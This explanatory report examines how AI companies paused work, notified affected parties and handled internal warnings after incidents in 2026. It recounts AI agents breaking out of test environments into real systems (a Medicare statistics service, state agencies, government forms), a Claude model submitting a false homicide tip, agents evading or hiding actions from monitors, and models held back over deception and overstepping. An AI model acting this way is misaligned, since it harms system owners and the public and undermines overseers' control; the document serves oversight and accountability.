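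Anthropic admits that this expensive programme overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, where its models later broke into real systems. After a review of old transcripts revealed those incidents in July, the company stopped outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

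### Launches that went ahead despite objections

Fewer launches over internal objections are well documented. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had pressed its safety staff to finish testing the original GPT-4o in about a week to meet a May launch date. OpenAI said it had not cut corners. In April 2025 OpenAI launched the sycophantic GPT-4o update although some testers thought it felt wrong. In 2026 OpenAI executives put release dates ahead of two employees' warning about unmonitored tests, although that warning did not concern a particular launch.

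In all three cases, people raised vague objections to a precise launch date. The safety staff in 2024 objected to having too little time, so they lacked the results that might have proved them right. The testers in 2025 had only an impression, and the employees in 2026 worried about something nobody was measuring. A manager who asks for evidence before postponing a launch will tend to reject this kind of warning, even though evidence is likely to be missing when tests are rushed or missing.

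One remedy is to make the tests a condition of launch. If a company decides in January that a model needs three weeks of testing, staff who get only one week in May can point to a broken rule without having to prove that the model is dangerous.

### When to start again

A pause should continue as long as another week of it would prevent more harm than it causes. In the earlier example, a 2% chance of 200 units of harm gives an expected harm of 4 units. Suppose that each week of the pause causes half a unit of harm and that repairs halve the remaining risk each week. The first week then prevents 2 units of expected harm, the second prevents 1, and the third prevents half a unit, which equals the harm that week causes. The company should therefore restart after two or three weeks, even though a small risk remains.

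Companies can't see the risk halving in practice, so they use exit criteria, conditions that must hold before work resumes. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that slowing down should mean giving a company "enough time" to meet a reasonable safety standard, not a fixed delay. When a pause has an announced end date, people are tempted to wait it out. In Anthropic's April programme, each reassigned team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

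Companies can also apply the criteria to one part of the work at a time, as Anthropic did when it re-certified each repaired training environment after the April freeze. When Anthropic restarted reinforcement learning in August, it kept some risky environments off until a person had examined them and kept others off until an improved monitor was ready. OpenAI checked its research jobs one at a time and moved safety and alignment work first. It continued with smaller runs before restarting the largest one.

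A partial restart gets most of the useful work going again and helps show whether the fix works while a failure would do less harm. But a small run may not show the problem. If a behaviour appears only after long training or when many agents work together, a week of good behaviour in a small run is weak evidence about a large one.

Rare failures are also hard to rule out. Suppose agents escape in one run in 1,000. If a team patches the flaw and then sees no escapes in 100 runs, it has learned almost nothing about whether the patch worked, because 100 runs would have no escapes about 90% of the time even without the patch. The team needs about 3,000 runs without an escape to be 95% confident that the rate has fallen below one in 1,000. Anthropic notes that cyber evaluations run many thousands of times, and at the original rate, 10,000 runs would produce about ten escapes.

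Attacking a fix usually reveals its weaknesses sooner than waiting for it to fail. OpenAI did this in its second pause, which followed the incident of 20 September 2026 and covered training, evaluation and tool use for all its most capable models. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, staff had to confirm that they had closed the gap and do more red teaming before work could resume. OpenAI also decided never to resume training the model involved, even though the reward system had correctly penalised the behaviour.

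OpenAI then set teams of agents to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and faulty settings that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool widely used in web software, so the pause also helped people outside OpenAI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the company fixed what it found and resumed training on 1 October.

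ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports an 11-day pause, which fits a count from 20 September, when staff stopped the affected run. But Condon's (2026) *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* reports that OpenAI announced the wider halt only on 25 September. If the wider halt began that day, most of the work stopped for about six days.

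It is unclear whether that was long enough. OpenAI concluded only that it had not found a route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, so a more difficult route may exist. In a pilot review earlier that year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had also found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI said that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

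A company can estimate how many flaws remain by having two teams search independently. Suppose one finds ten flaws and the other finds eight, with four on both lists. The second team found four of the first team's ten, or 40%, so its eight flaws are probably about 40% of the total, which would be 20. Together the teams found 14, leaving about six. The true number remaining is probably higher, because flaws that are hard for one team to find are usually hard for the other too. Even so, the company learns more from this estimate than from a list of completed repairs alone.

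An early restart usually fails because staff have fixed the hole they know about without learning how the model was behaving. The restart of 7 July 2026 lasted about a day. The August restart went better, but the September incident came 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, though possibly in a different run. OpenAI then widened the pause instead of patching the hole and carrying on. It has said it expects to "hit pause" again.

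### What the cases have in common

One might expect companies to act when they have a threshold written in advance, a measurable result, a step that is easy to reverse, and a senior person who is responsible for the decision. The table compares the ten cases in which companies acted with four in which OpenAI put speed first.

| Case | Cautious step taken? | Written condition triggered? | Evidence at the time |
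|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet delay, February 2025 | Yes | Not reported | Controlled trial, unclear result |
| Claude Opus 4 safeguards, May 2025 | Yes | Yes | Test results |
| Mythos training rollback, February 2026 | Yes | Not reported | Odd behaviour, no published figure |
| Environment freeze, April 2026 | Yes | Not reported | Growing backlog and training errors |
| Staff reassignment, April 2026 | Yes | Not reported | Security team's judgement |
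| Mythos limited release, April 2026 | Yes | Not reported | Test results |
| Anthropic's training and test pauses, summer 2026 | Yes | Not reported | Confirmed incidents |
| Astra slowdown, August 2026 | Yes | Yes | Test results and expert opinion |
| OpenAI's second pause, September 2026 | Yes | Yes, a safety case assumption failed | Confirmed incident |
| GPT-6.1 Astra held back, September 2026 | Yes | Not reported | Test results |
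| GPT-4o launch, May 2024 | No | Not reported | Complaints about rushed testing |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | No | No | Testers' impressions |
| Warnings about unmonitored tests, 2026 | No | Not reported | Employees' concerns |
| Hacking tests restarted, 7 July 2026 | No | Not reported | Confirmed intrusion |

Solid evidence is the most promising of the four factors. Companies had test results or a confirmed incident in seven of the ten cases where they acted, and in one of the four where they did not. That one case weakens the pattern, because OpenAI restarted its hacking tests two days after confirming a serious intrusion. Anthropic, in contrast, acted without either kind of evidence, moving 150 engineers based on a judgement.

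Reversibility doesn't distinguish the cases where companies acted from those where they didn't. A company can usually end a delay or a pause when it likes, and OpenAI could have done so with the ones it decided against. Having a senior person responsible isn't enough to ensure action either, since the employees who emailed about monitoring did reach top executives. In most of the cases where companies acted, the public doesn't know who made the decision.

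Written conditions seem to help. They triggered a response three times, and the table has no known case where a company met a written condition and ignored it. But companies acted in ten of the 14 cases, so if the three triggered conditions were assigned to cases at random, all three would fall among those ten about one time in three. The cases also aren't a random sample. They come from two companies, several followed from the same break-in, and a company has more reason to publicise a pause than a warning it rejected.

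A company that already wants to be careful is more likely to write thresholds, pay for good tests and give safety staff authority, so it might have made the same decision without the thresholds. Companies could investigate this by using their own records to compare the requests to stop that managers granted with those they refused.

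## Telling affected parties and authorities

A pause only protects people from future failures. If an agent has already entered an organisation's systems, that organisation often doesn't know, so the AI company has to tell it.

How long notification takes depends on when the count starts. Suppose the invoice assistant pays a customer's money to a forger on 1 March. A reviewer notices on 1 May, engineers confirm the mistake on 10 May, and the company phones the customer on 11 May. The delay is 71 days from the event, ten from discovery and one from confirmation.

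If a company counts its delay from the date it confirms a fault, it can make a long delay look short by investigating for longer. The discovery date is harder to manipulate, but using it favours companies that don't look for faults, because a fault that nobody finds has no discovery date. Whichever date the company uses, the customer has been without the money for all 71 days.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

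At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a tip through PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Philadelphia police collect information about unsolved killings. The model wrote that it might have information about a case and recalled someone matching the description near a street named on the page. The page described no suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Claude left the optional name and contact fields blank.

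Anthropic had instructed Claude to invent example tasks on randomly chosen webpages and carry them out. The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Based on the transcript, Anthropic believes Claude was producing sample content and wasn't trying to deceive anyone.

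The tip went to spam and never reached investigators. Officials did not explain why, so the filter may have caught it by design or by chance. In a murder inquiry, a false sighting could waste days of detectives' work or lead them to suspect an innocent person.

Anthropic discovered on 28 September that its AI model had submitted a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police, and stopped the automated test. It told the police on 7 October and met them the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). The police had not known about the tip and only then found it in their records. On 9 October Anthropic disclosed the case, along with several others, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The police had published their own statement first, "in the interests of full government transparency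 and accountability", according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*.

The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Detection and reporting were delayed for different reasons, and the complaint is mostly about monitoring, because Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and another nine to report it. Phoning the police within an hour of finding the tip would still have left them waiting 72 days, whereas if someone had noticed the form on the night it was submitted, they would have heard on 27 July even with the same nine-day delay in reporting.

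Anthropic was slow to find the tip, probably because it reviewed other tests first. Its review began in July with cybersecurity tests that were meant to have no internet access, and only later extended to tests that deliberately use live websites, according to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026).

The nine days are harder to explain. ITmedia reports that Anthropic notified the police after finishing its technical checks, and gives the date as 8 October, which may refer to the meeting. But Anthropic had a transcript containing the text of the tip, and the police could confirm the rest from their own records. In July the company took only three days to tell organisations that its models had broken into their systems. This time it may have wanted to notify several agencies together, since its report covered federal, state and local websites.

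Anthropic left most of the affected organisations unnamed, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, but they let the affected organisations decide how much the public learns. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* still reported that Anthropic's agents had also submitted 20 visa applications through a US State Department form. All were incomplete, and nobody considered them.

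After these discoveries, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. An earlier restriction had covered only cybersecurity tests and some other high-risk ones. The company will restore access once it has confirmed that its security and monitoring reliably catch this kind of behaviour. Anthropic tested its new safeguards on the reported cases, and they blocked every one. This is limited evidence that they would catch new cases, because engineers can usually build safeguards against failures they already know about.

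### OpenAI's email to Services Australia

OpenAI took longer to report a more serious incident. In June 2026 it gave an unreleased model a research question about government spending on medicines for skin conditions. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the model found a way into a statistics service run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The model ran commands there and retrieved internal files. OpenAI has found no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records.

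OpenAI found the breach while reviewing old training and test runs after the Hugging Face break-in. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and texts that a minister tabled in the Australian parliament:

- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had documented the breach internally.
- At 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, the team emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public.
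- Almost 36 hours later, the agency's staff found the email during a daily sweep of the inbox.
- On 15 September, they confirmed that the weakness was real.
- The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator heard nine days after the email.

The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that officials had learned of the breach almost three months late. His office heard about it roughly 92 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least 29 more to report it to the Australian government, which took another nine days to tell his office.

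OpenAI is also partly responsible for those nine days. An email about a "security vulnerability", sent to a public inbox, looks like the routine reports agencies get from independent researchers. A call to the agency's head of information security would probably have reached the right people the same day.

OpenAI has not publicly given a good excuse for the 29 days. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, the company apologised and conceded that it should have responded better. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, repeated the apology at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes him as saying "it is better to inform, even with partial information". He said OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately and keep them updated, and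 that it was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025.

IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) describes activity the same review found on three other Australian sites. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents tried and failed to get past access controls, and the data they downloaded appears to have been public. At a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales, a model used a public mapping tool and received configuration details and logs as well as statistics. At Victoria's health department, agents found an exposed access key and used it to query a reporting system.

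OpenAI said it was unclear how much of the Victorian information should have been accessible, because that depended on the agency's policies. This is a strong argument against waiting for confirmation before notifying the owner of a system. A company may not be able to tell whether its agent did anything unauthorised until it asks the owner, and asking already gives the owner most of the information a notification would.

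Early notice also wastes recipients' time if a company reports every oddity. According to News' *Global AI companies investigating tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes by late September, most of which were not known to have caused real harm. Many did not affect anyone outside the companies. For those that did, a company could sort the notices by what the recipient needs to do. An agency that has to change its passwords should get a phone call the same day, while one whose public charts an AI agent downloaded in an odd way can get an email the following week.

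If executives and lawyers must approve every word of a notice, it can also be delayed for a month even when everyone agrees that somebody should be told. A company could let its security team send the first private notice without their approval, within a fixed time, and leave only the public announcement to executives.

### Corrections to early notices

Anyone who reports early will get some things wrong. OpenAI told Services Australia in its 10 September email that it had found "no evidence" that the model had accessed credentials (passwords and access keys). In its statement 18 days later, OpenAI listed credentials among what the model had retrieved.

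A security team needs to know this urgently, because stolen credentials keep working until someone changes them. "No evidence" may have honestly described what OpenAI had found by then, but a busy reader could take it as an all-clear. It would have been safer for OpenAI to say that the check was unfinished and advise the agency to change its credentials in the meantime.

Anthropic also had to correct a disclosure. On 30 July it described three break-ins by its models, which it had found by searching about 141,000 test runs. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, it found a set that the search had missed, which included a fourth break-in from January. It notified those affected and widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, but found no other cases as serious. It published the correction and the results of the wider search on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent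 cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The first disclosure was incomplete because Anthropic had hurried, but waiting for the full search would have left three organisations uninformed for weeks.

OpenAI's misalignment reporting framework, introduced in September, is meant to get cases published before the company has settled their causes. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* (2026) summarises the first six reports, and their dates show why OpenAI wanted to publish faster. On 15 May, a model looking for revenue data tried access keys that people had accidentally left in public code, and one worked. OpenAI discovered this ten days later but did not publish it until mid-September, 114 days after the discovery.

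A company that publishes a report still needs to notify the people affected. Without a direct message, the owner of that key would have to read OpenAI's report and recognise the incident from an anonymous description before knowing to cancel the key.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

Sometimes the danger comes from a user, and the company has to decide whether to tell the police. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT account whose owner had, over several days, described scenarios involving gun violence. The Decoder reported that about a dozen employees discussed alerting the Canadian police, but management decided against it, and OpenAI banned the account.

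On 10 February 2026 the account's 18-year-old owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in one of Canada's worst mass shootings. About 25 others were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

OpenAI's threshold for a referral was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. The company said it had not identified credible or imminent planning (*ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago*, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). Someone who writes about shootings for days without mentioning a target or a date might not meet that threshold, however alarming the messages are.

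OpenAI contacted the police after the shooting. British Columbia officials have complained that the company did not mention the flagged account at a meeting on 11 February and asked for a contact in the national police only the next day, according to Particle's *OpenAI Flagged Tumbler Ridge Suspect in 2025*.

The company defended its decision and described changes to its rules in a letter to Canada's AI minister. O'Leary (2026), its vice president of global policy, wrote that OpenAI tries to spot signs of serious violence while protecting the privacy of the vast majority of users, who do nothing wrong. OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, so staff can refer a case even if the user never discusses the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have referred the account under the new criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult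 cases. The company also promised a direct point of contact with the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who come back.

The last promise addresses a weakness in banning people. The attacker had a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI found only after the attacker's name became public. When OpenAI banned the first account, it lost track of a person who worried its staff, and because it told no one, nobody else had reason to start watching.

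Besides protecting privacy, the argument for a high threshold is that it limits false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company bans 10,000 accounts a year for violent content, and that five of the owners will go on to attack someone. A strict rule refers one of the five to the police, along with ten harmless people, while a looser rule refers four, along with 200 harmless people. The looser rule therefore sends the police to about 63 more harmless people for each additional attacker it identifies.

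Some of those 63 will be teenagers writing grim stories, and an armed officer at the door can do real harm. A visit also won't always prevent the attack. If it did so only one time in ten, the looser rule would mean about 630 needless visits for each attack prevented, which many people would still accept to stop a mass shooting. The Tumbler Ridge account was also not typical of the 10,000. When a dozen trained reviewers argue about whether to call the police, their disagreement is itself evidence of risk, and a company could reasonably refer the case even if it fails the written test.

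### What the law requires

Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* reports that on 9 October, the day Anthropic published its report, Trump administration officials said they now required AI companies to notify affected parties and address security incidents involving their models. The White House called the events "unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems", a harsher description than Anthropic's "minimal real-world impact".

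State and European rules set more specific deadlines, but they require companies to tell a regulator, not the victim. California's SB 53, which also protects whistleblowers, took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets deadlines in days. The last column applies each deadline to the Medicare breach, counting from 12 August, the latest date OpenAI could have discovered it.

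| Rule | When the clock starts | Deadline | Who receives the report | Models used only inside the company | Last day for the Medicare breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Discovery | 15 days | California's Office of Emergency Services | Covered | 27 August |
| RAISE Act | When the developer determines that an incident occurred | 72 hours | New York State | Covered | 15 August |
| EU AI Act | Not fixed in days | "Without undue delay" | EU AI Office | Doubtful | None |
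| EU code of practice | When the developer becomes aware of the incident | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | EU AI Office | Doubtful | 17 August |

OpenAI sent its email on 10 September, two weeks after the latest of these dates, but it probably broke none of the rules. California's SB 53 mostly covers incidents that involve death, injury or catastrophe, and its exception for deceptive models probably doesn't apply to a model that was trying to get statistics. The RAISE Act, which largely follows California's definitions, was not yet in force. The EU's rules apply to models that a company places on the European market, but this model was an internal experiment, and the system it broke into was Australian.

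The Philadelphia tip falls outside the rules for similar reasons. If SB 53 had applied, the deadline would have been 13 October, and Anthropic would have met it six days early. Under New York's 72-hour rule, the deadline would have been 1 October if Anthropic had determined on the day of discovery that this was an incident, and Anthropic would have missed it by six days.

SB 53 also gives developers 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. This rule would not have covered Tumbler Ridge, because it applies only to the kinds of incident the law defines, and a user describing violence to a chatbot isn't one of them. The European code requires a report within ten days of a death, but only if the model's involvement led to it, directly or indirectly.

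California's SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of any catastrophic risks they have assessed from using their own models internally. But it exempts these summaries and the incident reports from the state's public records law, so an organisation whose servers an agent had entered could not use that law to find out whether a report mentioned it.

Australia's government plans AI safety legislation for 2027, and Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches. The definition of a breach will matter more than how long companies have to report one. A 24-hour deadline that applied only to deaths and catastrophes would have covered neither the Medicare breach nor the false tip. A two-week deadline for telling a system's owner about any unauthorised access would have required OpenAI to send its email at least 15 days earlier.

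## Why warnings stall inside organisations

OpenAI's security team wrote up the Medicare breach, then took at least 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. People in hospitals, factories and government agencies have similarly delayed reporting bad news, and researchers were studying why long before AI companies existed.

Explanations differ on where warnings stall. People may stop seeing a danger as unusual, or see it and keep quiet. A warning may also get lost between departments, or reach a manager who carries on regardless. A remedy for one of these failures may do little for the others. For example, an anonymous hotline can help people who are afraid to speak up, but it is no use if an executive has already read the warning and not acted on it.

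### How an alarming result becomes normal

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber rings were meant to seal. Engineers had known for years that gas sometimes damaged the rings. Many people concluded that NASA managers had knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to a schedule.

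The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied NASA's records and the investigators' interviews for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), and concluded that engineers had come to accept damage to the shuttle's O-rings while following the agency's own procedures. The original design allowed no damage. When engineers first found some, in 1981, they studied it, judged the risk acceptable and flew again. The shuttle came back safely, which seemed to prove them right, so they treated that amount of damage as normal when they judged the next case, and they repeated this for years. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

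Her evidence is an in-depth study of one accident. NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, after insulating foam broke off and struck its wing. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights, and the official investigators recognised the same pattern. Still, two disasters at one agency can't show how often engineers accept an oddity and turn out to be right.

If the theory applies to AI companies, their records should show people noticing milder versions of a failure, explaining them and continuing. OpenAI's records show this to some extent. An employee told TIME that incidents like the Hugging Face break-in had been happening for a while, and in June 2026 on-call staff traced an alarm to a hacking test and let the test continue.

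But a simpler explanation fits equally well. OpenAI had not yet listed the behaviours that staff must escalate, so the responders may have had no rule to follow. The failed shutdown of 20 September helps a little in distinguishing the two explanations. OpenAI had stricter rules by then, yet it still found that staff had misread alerts as failed attempts. Treating a crossed boundary as harmless despite a rule against crossing it is fairly close to what NASA's engineers did. However, staff who had worked under a rule for only a few weeks might make the same mistake out of inexperience.

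### Why people keep quiet

*Organizational Silence* (2000), by the management researchers Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken, is the standard account of employees' reluctance to speak up. They argue that many managers dislike criticism and assume they know best, so they keep decisions to themselves and create few ways for staff to disagree. Staff compare experiences and conclude that speaking up is pointless or dangerous. New staff pick up this belief from colleagues without testing it.

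That paper was theoretical, but in 2003 the two researchers and Patricia Hewlin published interviews with 40 employees. Of these, 85% recalled at least one important concern they had felt unable to raise with a boss. The most common reason was fear that others would think badly of them.

A manager can easily mistake this silence for good news. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) describes an interview with a director at a large technology company who had never consulted its fairness team. He said ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was "well-managed", but academics had publicly criticised its algorithms for racial bias several times.

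A team may report few mistakes because its members are unwilling to admit them. In the 1990s Amy Edmondson, now at Harvard Business School, studied drug errors in eight hospital units. She expected the better-led units to make fewer errors, but they recorded more. She concluded that nurses in those units were more willing to report mistakes, and went on to study what she called psychological safety, a team's shared belief that its members can take risks such as admitting an error or questioning a superior. In her 1999 study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company, teams with more psychological safety were more likely to discuss mistakes and ask for feedback.

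Suppose one team makes 20 errors a month and reports four of them, and another makes 12 and reports nine. Anyone who sees only the reports will think the second team makes more than twice as many errors as the first. Eight hospital units are a small sample, and a unit with sicker patients may also record more errors, but any count that depends on people's willingness to report can mislead in the same way.

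At AI companies too, a low incident count can reflect undetected incidents, though psychological safety may not be the main reason counts differ between companies. Anthropic found its fourth break-in because it was gathering transcripts for an outside investigator, and then searched hundreds of millions more. A rival that never looked would have fewer break-ins on record, however comfortable its staff felt about speaking up.

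People who do speak may soften the message. In 1970, the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser showed that people asked to give a stranger a message passed on good news more readily and fully than bad news, even though they had no part in causing the news. They called this the "mum effect", from keeping mum.

Mark Keil, who studies failing software projects, and his colleagues studied people's reluctance to report bad news at work. In role-playing experiments in the United States and Singapore, published in 2003, participants imagined that they knew a project was in serious trouble. They were more willing to report it when the imagined company welcomed bad news, and less willing when the manager had no other way of finding out. The second result is worrying for anyone who depends on specialists, because a specialist's manager often has no other way to learn of a problem. Participants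 risked nothing by saying they would report the trouble, so the experiments may overstate how willing people are to do so in a real company.

The mum effect predicts that a warning will be blunter among colleagues than when it reaches the people in charge. That may have happened before the GPT-4o update of 2025, since employees later described a specific complaint about flattery, while OpenAI mentioned only unease about the model's tone. However, the testers had no sycophancy scores to report, and vague evidence would produce a vague warning even if nobody softened it.

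In most of the known AI cases, staff raised their concerns, so silence is a poor explanation for why the warnings stalled. The GPT-4o testers set up a chat channel about their worry, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives about unmonitored tests, and about a dozen staff discussed whether to call the Canadian police. But outsiders are more likely to learn of cases in which people spoke up, because those leave emails behind, whereas nobody outside these companies would know if an engineer saw a problem in 2026 and decided not to mention it.

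### Warnings that get lost between departments

Vaughan's second explanation for Challenger was what she called structural secrecy, which can happen without anyone concealing anything. Specialists can't easily judge work outside their field. Reports also get shorter as they go up, so senior people see a conclusion without the doubts behind it, and they assume that someone below has checked it.

On the night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, advised against flying in such cold weather. NASA managers challenged their data, and Thiokol's own managers then withdrew the advice. The officials who made the final decision to launch never heard about the disagreement.

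An important caveat can be lost even when everyone who summarises a finding usually passes such caveats on. If each person has an 80% chance of keeping the caveat, it has only a 41% chance of surviving four summaries.

Reorganisations make this worse, because people lose track of who knows what. An intern at a large technology company told Ali and colleagues that his team had three bosses during his three months there, and that he couldn't access knowledge that would have kept him from repeating old projects. Ali and colleagues point out that a reorganisation could also break up relationships that ethics staff had taken time to build with product teams.

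Of all these theories, structural secrecy best fits what happened at OpenAI over the summer. It predicts that after a failure, investigators will find that somebody in the organisation already knew about the problem. One team at OpenAI had seen the agents' message board in late May, but the people who led the response to the July outage had never heard of it.

The lack of a shared register of findings would explain this just as well, and it suggests an easy fix. But Vaughan's account gives reason to expect only limited help from a register, since NASA had plenty of records about the damaged O-rings. A register helps only if someone responding to an alarm on a holiday weekend thinks to search it and recognises the relevant entry, even though a researcher wrote it for other researchers.

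### Managers who hear a warning and carry on

Keil and his colleagues call a manager's failure to heed bad news the "deaf effect". In a 2006 laboratory experiment, Michael Cuellar, Keil and Roy Johnson asked participants to decide whether to continue a software project after someone had reported serious problems with it. Participants took the report more seriously, and were less willing to continue, when it came from someone credible. Managers may therefore heed or ignore the same warning depending on who delivers it, so they may overlook a junior tester's finding even when it is sound.

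In 2026, executives told worried OpenAI employees that tests had to move quickly. This may have been an example of the deaf effect, or the executives may have understood the warning and decided that the release date mattered more. The two are hard to tell apart from outside. If the executives did understand, incentives explain their decision, and a more credible messenger would not have changed it. OpenAI's decision not to report the Tumbler Ridge account to the police is even easier to explain without psychology, because the company had a written threshold for referrals and management judged that the account fell below it.

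In *Selling Issues to Top Management* (1993), Jane Dutton and Susan Ashford argued that because executives can attend to only a few of the problems competing for their time, staff have to sell an issue by choosing when to raise it, whom to involve and how to connect it to something the executives already care about. Dutton, Ashford and two colleagues later collected 82 accounts of such attempts at a hospital (2001). Managers there associated success with tactics such as tying an issue to the business plan and involving the right people early. The managers were explaining their own successes and failures, so they may have given their tactics too much credit.

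Staff who work on AI ethics may present their concerns as ways to improve the product or avoid losing money. One told Ali and colleagues that she rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to a product team, and instead offered to help make a better product. This can work when the fault makes the product worse, but it's much harder when the remedy is to delay the product or not build it. Another interviewee had worked at a company that depended on users' attention. He had to prove that leaving a harmful feature alone would lose more money than restraining it, and he never saw anyone succeed.

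The theory predicts that executives are more likely to act on warnings that match their existing worries. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra over deception and overstepping just before a White House meeting about AI safety, while the employees' emails about monitoring arrived when executives were anxious about release dates. The comparison is suggestive at most, because test results also supported the Astra warning. A rule that treats a failed test as a reason to stop would remove the need to persuade executives.

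### What AI and software staff report

Studies of people who do this work mostly find that they can see problems but lack the power to fix them. In *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed 26 people working on responsible AI in industry. Their most common complaints were that nobody was accountable and that decision-makers reacted only to outside pressure. At a workshop on the early findings, participants recommended that people at several levels of a company have a veto.

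*It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 115 software engineers in 2022 about ethical concerns they had had at work, and interviewed 21 of them. In their accounts, the size of a concern affected how likely it was to be acted on. One engineer reported a possible fault in software that simulated construction cranes. The company investigated at once because there had been several prominent crane accidents, and it traced the fault to a data entry error. Another engineer, who worked for a payday lender, objected to the whole business but thought there was no point in saying so because the founders would just let him leave.

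That difference probably carries over to AI companies. A finding that an agent can reach the internet through a badly configured server is like the crane fault, because everyone wants the problem fixed. A finding that the company is training models faster than it can check them is a criticism of the schedule, and even a sympathetic manager may not be able to do much about it.

Widder and colleagues also found that money worries, immigration status and company culture limited what engineers felt able to do. An engineer whose visa depends on an employer takes a bigger risk by objecting than a colleague who could quickly find another job.

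Ali and colleagues conducted 25 interviews, mostly with people who worked on AI ethics at technology companies. Product teams were usually friendly to these workers, but problems arose when a recommendation threatened a launch date or a performance target. Teams also often asked for advice only after they had trained the model. One man left his company because he expected that he would have to stop a launch at the last minute, with no protection if he did. The researchers approached more than 150 people, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice, so the interviews may well miss the worst experiences.

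More recent surveys give some numbers. Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, questioned 217 software workers in August 2024 and January 2025. Of these, 123 said their employer's software raised ethical issues, and the researchers asked this group what happened next:

- 61% felt that the company valued their opinions on these issues.
- 25% could rarely or never intervene when they noticed a problem.
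- 19% rarely or never told more senior colleagues what they thought.
- 27% said that telling senior colleagues rarely or never affected the product.

A rough comparison of the last two figures suggests that people not raising concerns and companies not heeding them are both common, and to a similar degree. A company that only encouraged people to speak up would therefore address about half of the problem. Deadlines also made things worse. Of the 22 respondents whose companies put release dates first, 14 said this interfered with ethical considerations, though this is a very small sample.

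In Olson and colleagues' survey, women and Black respondents were more likely than men and white respondents to feel that the company valued their views. This seems to contradict Ali and colleagues' interviews, in which people said that speaking up was riskier for staff from marginalised groups. The survey's sample may explain the difference. More than half of the respondents were either white men from richer countries or Black women from poorer ones, so Olson and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of race, sex and country.

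In a 2024 survey of 421 developers, published by researchers in Oslo in January 2026, over half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company (IT Brew, 2026). The survey predates the incidents that made AI agents front-page news.

Widder (2024), in *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*, argues that companies' preference for numbers pushes aside what people know from experience. With its April 2025 GPT-4o update, for example, OpenAI gave more weight to an A/B test than to its testers' unease. But Widder's argument can understate how useful numbers are. A senior employee can't easily dismiss a junior colleague's warning when a failure rate supports it.

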